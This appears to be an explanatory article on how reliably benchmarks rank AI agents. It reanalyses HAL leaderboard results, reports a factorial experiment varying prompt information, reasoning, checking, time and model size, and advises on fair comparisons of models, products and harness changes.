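Adding tasks would make these rankings only slightly more reliable. With HAL's existing harnesses, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of ranking models by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability could rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

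Adding different benchmarks helps more if the goal is to find the model that does best across many kinds of work. A model may be better at web browsing than at scientific programming, and a single benchmark cannot distinguish that specific strength from general ability. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. A company that only needs an agent for web browsing would gain less from this, because results in scientific programming are of little use for predicting how well an agent browses.

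Spreading the tasks more evenly across benchmarks could also save money. The full set of HAL evaluations cost more than $47,000, and a more even allocation could achieve comparable reliability for about $19,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, 83% less than the full set, though part of that larger saving comes from accepting a slightly lower reliability of 0.71.

The team compared its estimates of general ability with the models' results on four benchmarks outside HAL. The estimates put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as those benchmarks did, compared with 73% for a simple average of HAL scores. (The paper gives these as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, of 0.789 and 0.463.) This is encouraging, but three of the comparisons had only six or seven models, and two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, are closely related to benchmarks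 in HAL.

### Too few harnesses to be precise

The main limitation of the reanalysis is that HAL used only two harnesses on six of its benchmarks and three on the others, which makes the estimates very uncertain. The 95% interval for agreement between harnesses on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the two harnesses might agree almost never or reasonably often. On CORE-Bench Hard, the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947.

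On some benchmarks, few models ran in more than one harness. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, HAL tested 13 models in 14 combinations of model and harness, so only one model ran in both harnesses. On the SWE-bench sample, 24 models produced 26 combinations, so at most two models ran in more than one harness. One or two models are too few to determine whether a second harness would preserve the ranking of the others. For these benchmarks, the estimates depend heavily on the statistical assumptions that Hardy and colleagues made before seeing the data.

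The reliability estimates also assume that HAL's harnesses are a sample of the harnesses people use. Much of the overlap between benchmarks comes from one general-purpose harness, which the team that ran the leaderboard built. If customers' harnesses differ from one another more than HAL's do, the rankings would be less reliable than the estimates suggest.

Reliability also depends on which models are in the comparison. HAL's 54 entries range from very weak to strong, and the same model at two reasoning efforts counts as two models. Most buyers are choosing between close rivals, and on a leaderboard limited to those, the differences between models would be smaller, which lowers reliability. In the invented example, halving the standard deviation between models cuts σ²_M from 1 to 0.25, and the reliability with 50 tasks and two harnesses falls from 0.64 to 0.31.

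All these figures concern rankings. A claim that a model solves at least 80% of some type of task requires a reliable score as well as a reliable ranking, so harness effects that raise every model's score equally also count as errors. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A reliable result can still be wrong, since a benchmark with broken tasks could give the same misleading ranking every time.

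### Varying five settings at once

HAL collected its results for a leaderboard, which left many combinations of model and harness untested. Wiedmann and colleagues instead planned their experiment so that they could measure interactions directly. They built one agent and varied five settings:

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | none; name of a suitable specialist model; how to operate it; full recipe for the task |
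| Reasoning | none; written before each action and discarded; written and kept |
| Checking | no instruction; a request to check; a report of the evidence; an instruction not to submit without convincing evidence |
| Time | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Model | Qwen3.5 in three sizes, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters |

A *factorial* design such as this one tests every combination of settings, here 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. Changing one setting at a time would have required far fewer runs, but it could not show whether the effect of extra time depends on the information in the prompt. Running every configuration five times on each of four tasks took 8,640 runs.

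The tasks were estimating the distances of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, finding promoter regions in DNA and predicting how RNA molecules fold. For each task, the agent could use a specialist model that other scientists had published. Three of the specialists outperformed the agent's own model. On the astronomy questions, the specialist was worse, so the best strategy was to ignore it.

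Averaged across tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others, but the share varied widely: it was 18% for the astronomy questions and 72% for RNA folding. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing two configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. Agents could easily run out of time under the limits of 5 to 20 minutes, so the share of configurations that finish only in some runs might be lower in evaluations that allow hours.

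Completed runs did not always give useful answers either. In more than half of those on galaxy images, the result was not clearly better than a trivial guess. On the astronomy questions, the model scored 96.7% when it answered directly, but the agents averaged 68.5%, close to the specialist's 67.1%, apparently because many of them relied on the weaker specialist. This drop would have been hard to predict by comparing the models alone.

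Adding information to the prompt had the largest effect of any setting, and it also lowered costs and made the agents' stated confidence more accurate. It may have had a larger effect than model size partly because the researchers varied it more widely. Their prompts ranged from no information to a complete recipe, while the three models they used were closely related.

The interactions probably apply more widely than that ranking. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a strong enough model to use it. An evaluator who tested longer time limits with a vague prompt and the small model would therefore find no benefit, while one who used a detailed prompt would find some. Telling agents to check their answers barely changed how much checking they did, but giving them a dedicated checking tool changed it substantially. These findings come from four tasks that all involve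 operating a specialist model, so they need testing in areas such as software repair and customer service.

### Fair tests for three different claims

A published comparison usually supports one of three claims: that one model is better than another, that one product is better than another, or that a change to a harness helped. The table shows each claim as it applies to Astra and Fable.

| | Better model | Better product | Helpful change |
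|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is Astra better than Fable across harnesses? | Is Codex with Astra better than Claude Code with Fable? | Does keeping its earlier reasoning help Astra? |
| Systems to test | both models in each of several harnesses | each product as customers use it | Astra in one harness, with the setting on and off |
| What to keep the same | tasks, prompts and limits | tasks, users' requests, and the time or money allowed | everything except the setting |
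| Best use of extra money | more harnesses | more tasks from the buyer's own work | more runs, then other models |

#### Which model is better?

Evaluators who want to compare models should test all of them in several harnesses and report the results for each harness. They should include harnesses from independent developers as well as each company's own, since a set built for OpenAI's models would favour Astra.

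Suppose Astra beats Fable by 6 points in one harness and 2 in another. The average lead is 4 points, but two results are too few to predict much about a third harness. The usual 95% interval for the average lead runs from about −21 to 29 points. Now suppose the two agents are compared in six harnesses, and Astra's leads are 6, 2, −1, 5, 3 and 3 points. The average lead falls to 3 points, but the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 5.6, which is reasonable evidence that Astra is better across harnesses of this kind. Both intervals apply only to the tasks tested.

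Running 50 tasks on each of six harnesses would take 300 attempts per model, or about $550 at HAL's 2025 average of $1.84 per attempt. The engineering could cost more, because someone has to connect every model to every harness and read enough trajectories to make sure that failed connections are not counted as wrong answers.

The test may also show that Astra is better in some harnesses and Fable in others, with almost no difference on average. Evaluators should then report that neither model is better overall and identify the harnesses where each does better.

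#### Which product is better?

In a comparison of products, putting Astra and Fable in the same harness would remove each product's own harness, which is part of what the customer is paying for. Codex and Claude Code should run with the settings, permissions and approval process the customer plans to use. If staff will answer approval requests at work, someone should answer them in the test.

Extra tasks are a good use of money here because, in the invented example, increasing the number of tasks from 10 to 50 raises the reliability of the systems' ranking from 0.85 to 0.97. A law firm should take those tasks from its own work rather than from repositories of Python code, and it should run each task several times if it needs to know how consistently the products perform.

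The test should also use requests as detailed as those that employees normally write. If the interactions that Wiedmann and colleagues found also occur in commercial products, one product could do better with a full page of instructions and the other with a single sentence.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to give both products the same time limit or the same budget, since one may be slower and the other more expensive. Reporting each product's success rate, cost and time lets buyers apply their own priorities. The comparison does not show whether the winner's model or its harness was responsible, and a new version of either product could change the result.

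#### Did a change to the harness help?

To test one change, a developer should run the same version of the model on the same tasks in two copies of the harness that differ only in that change. Alternating between the copies, instead of finishing one copy's runs first, protects the comparison if the hosting company updates the model partway through. The tasks should be ones the developer did not use to design the change, or the harness may be tuned to the test.

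OpenAI changed two settings in its July experiment, so the rise from 13.3% to 38.3% does not show how much each one contributed. Testing four versions of the harness would separate their effects: one with neither setting, one that only keeps the reasoning, one that only summarises old messages, and one with both. The test would also show whether the settings interact, since summaries might be much more useful when there is earlier reasoning to summarise.

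OpenAI used public games, which its engineers could study while working on the harness. ARC Prize's September test is stronger evidence that the two settings help, because it used non-public games and the gain was large with a newer model. But the adapted harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 36 points at maximum reasoning effort, compared with more than 80 at low effort.

Showing that a harness change helps models in general requires testing it on several models. On ARC-AGI-3, scores were higher in the adapted harness than in the standard one by 16.5 points for Fable 5.2, 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 47.7 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer who had tested only one of these models could have guessed that the others would improve, but not by how much.
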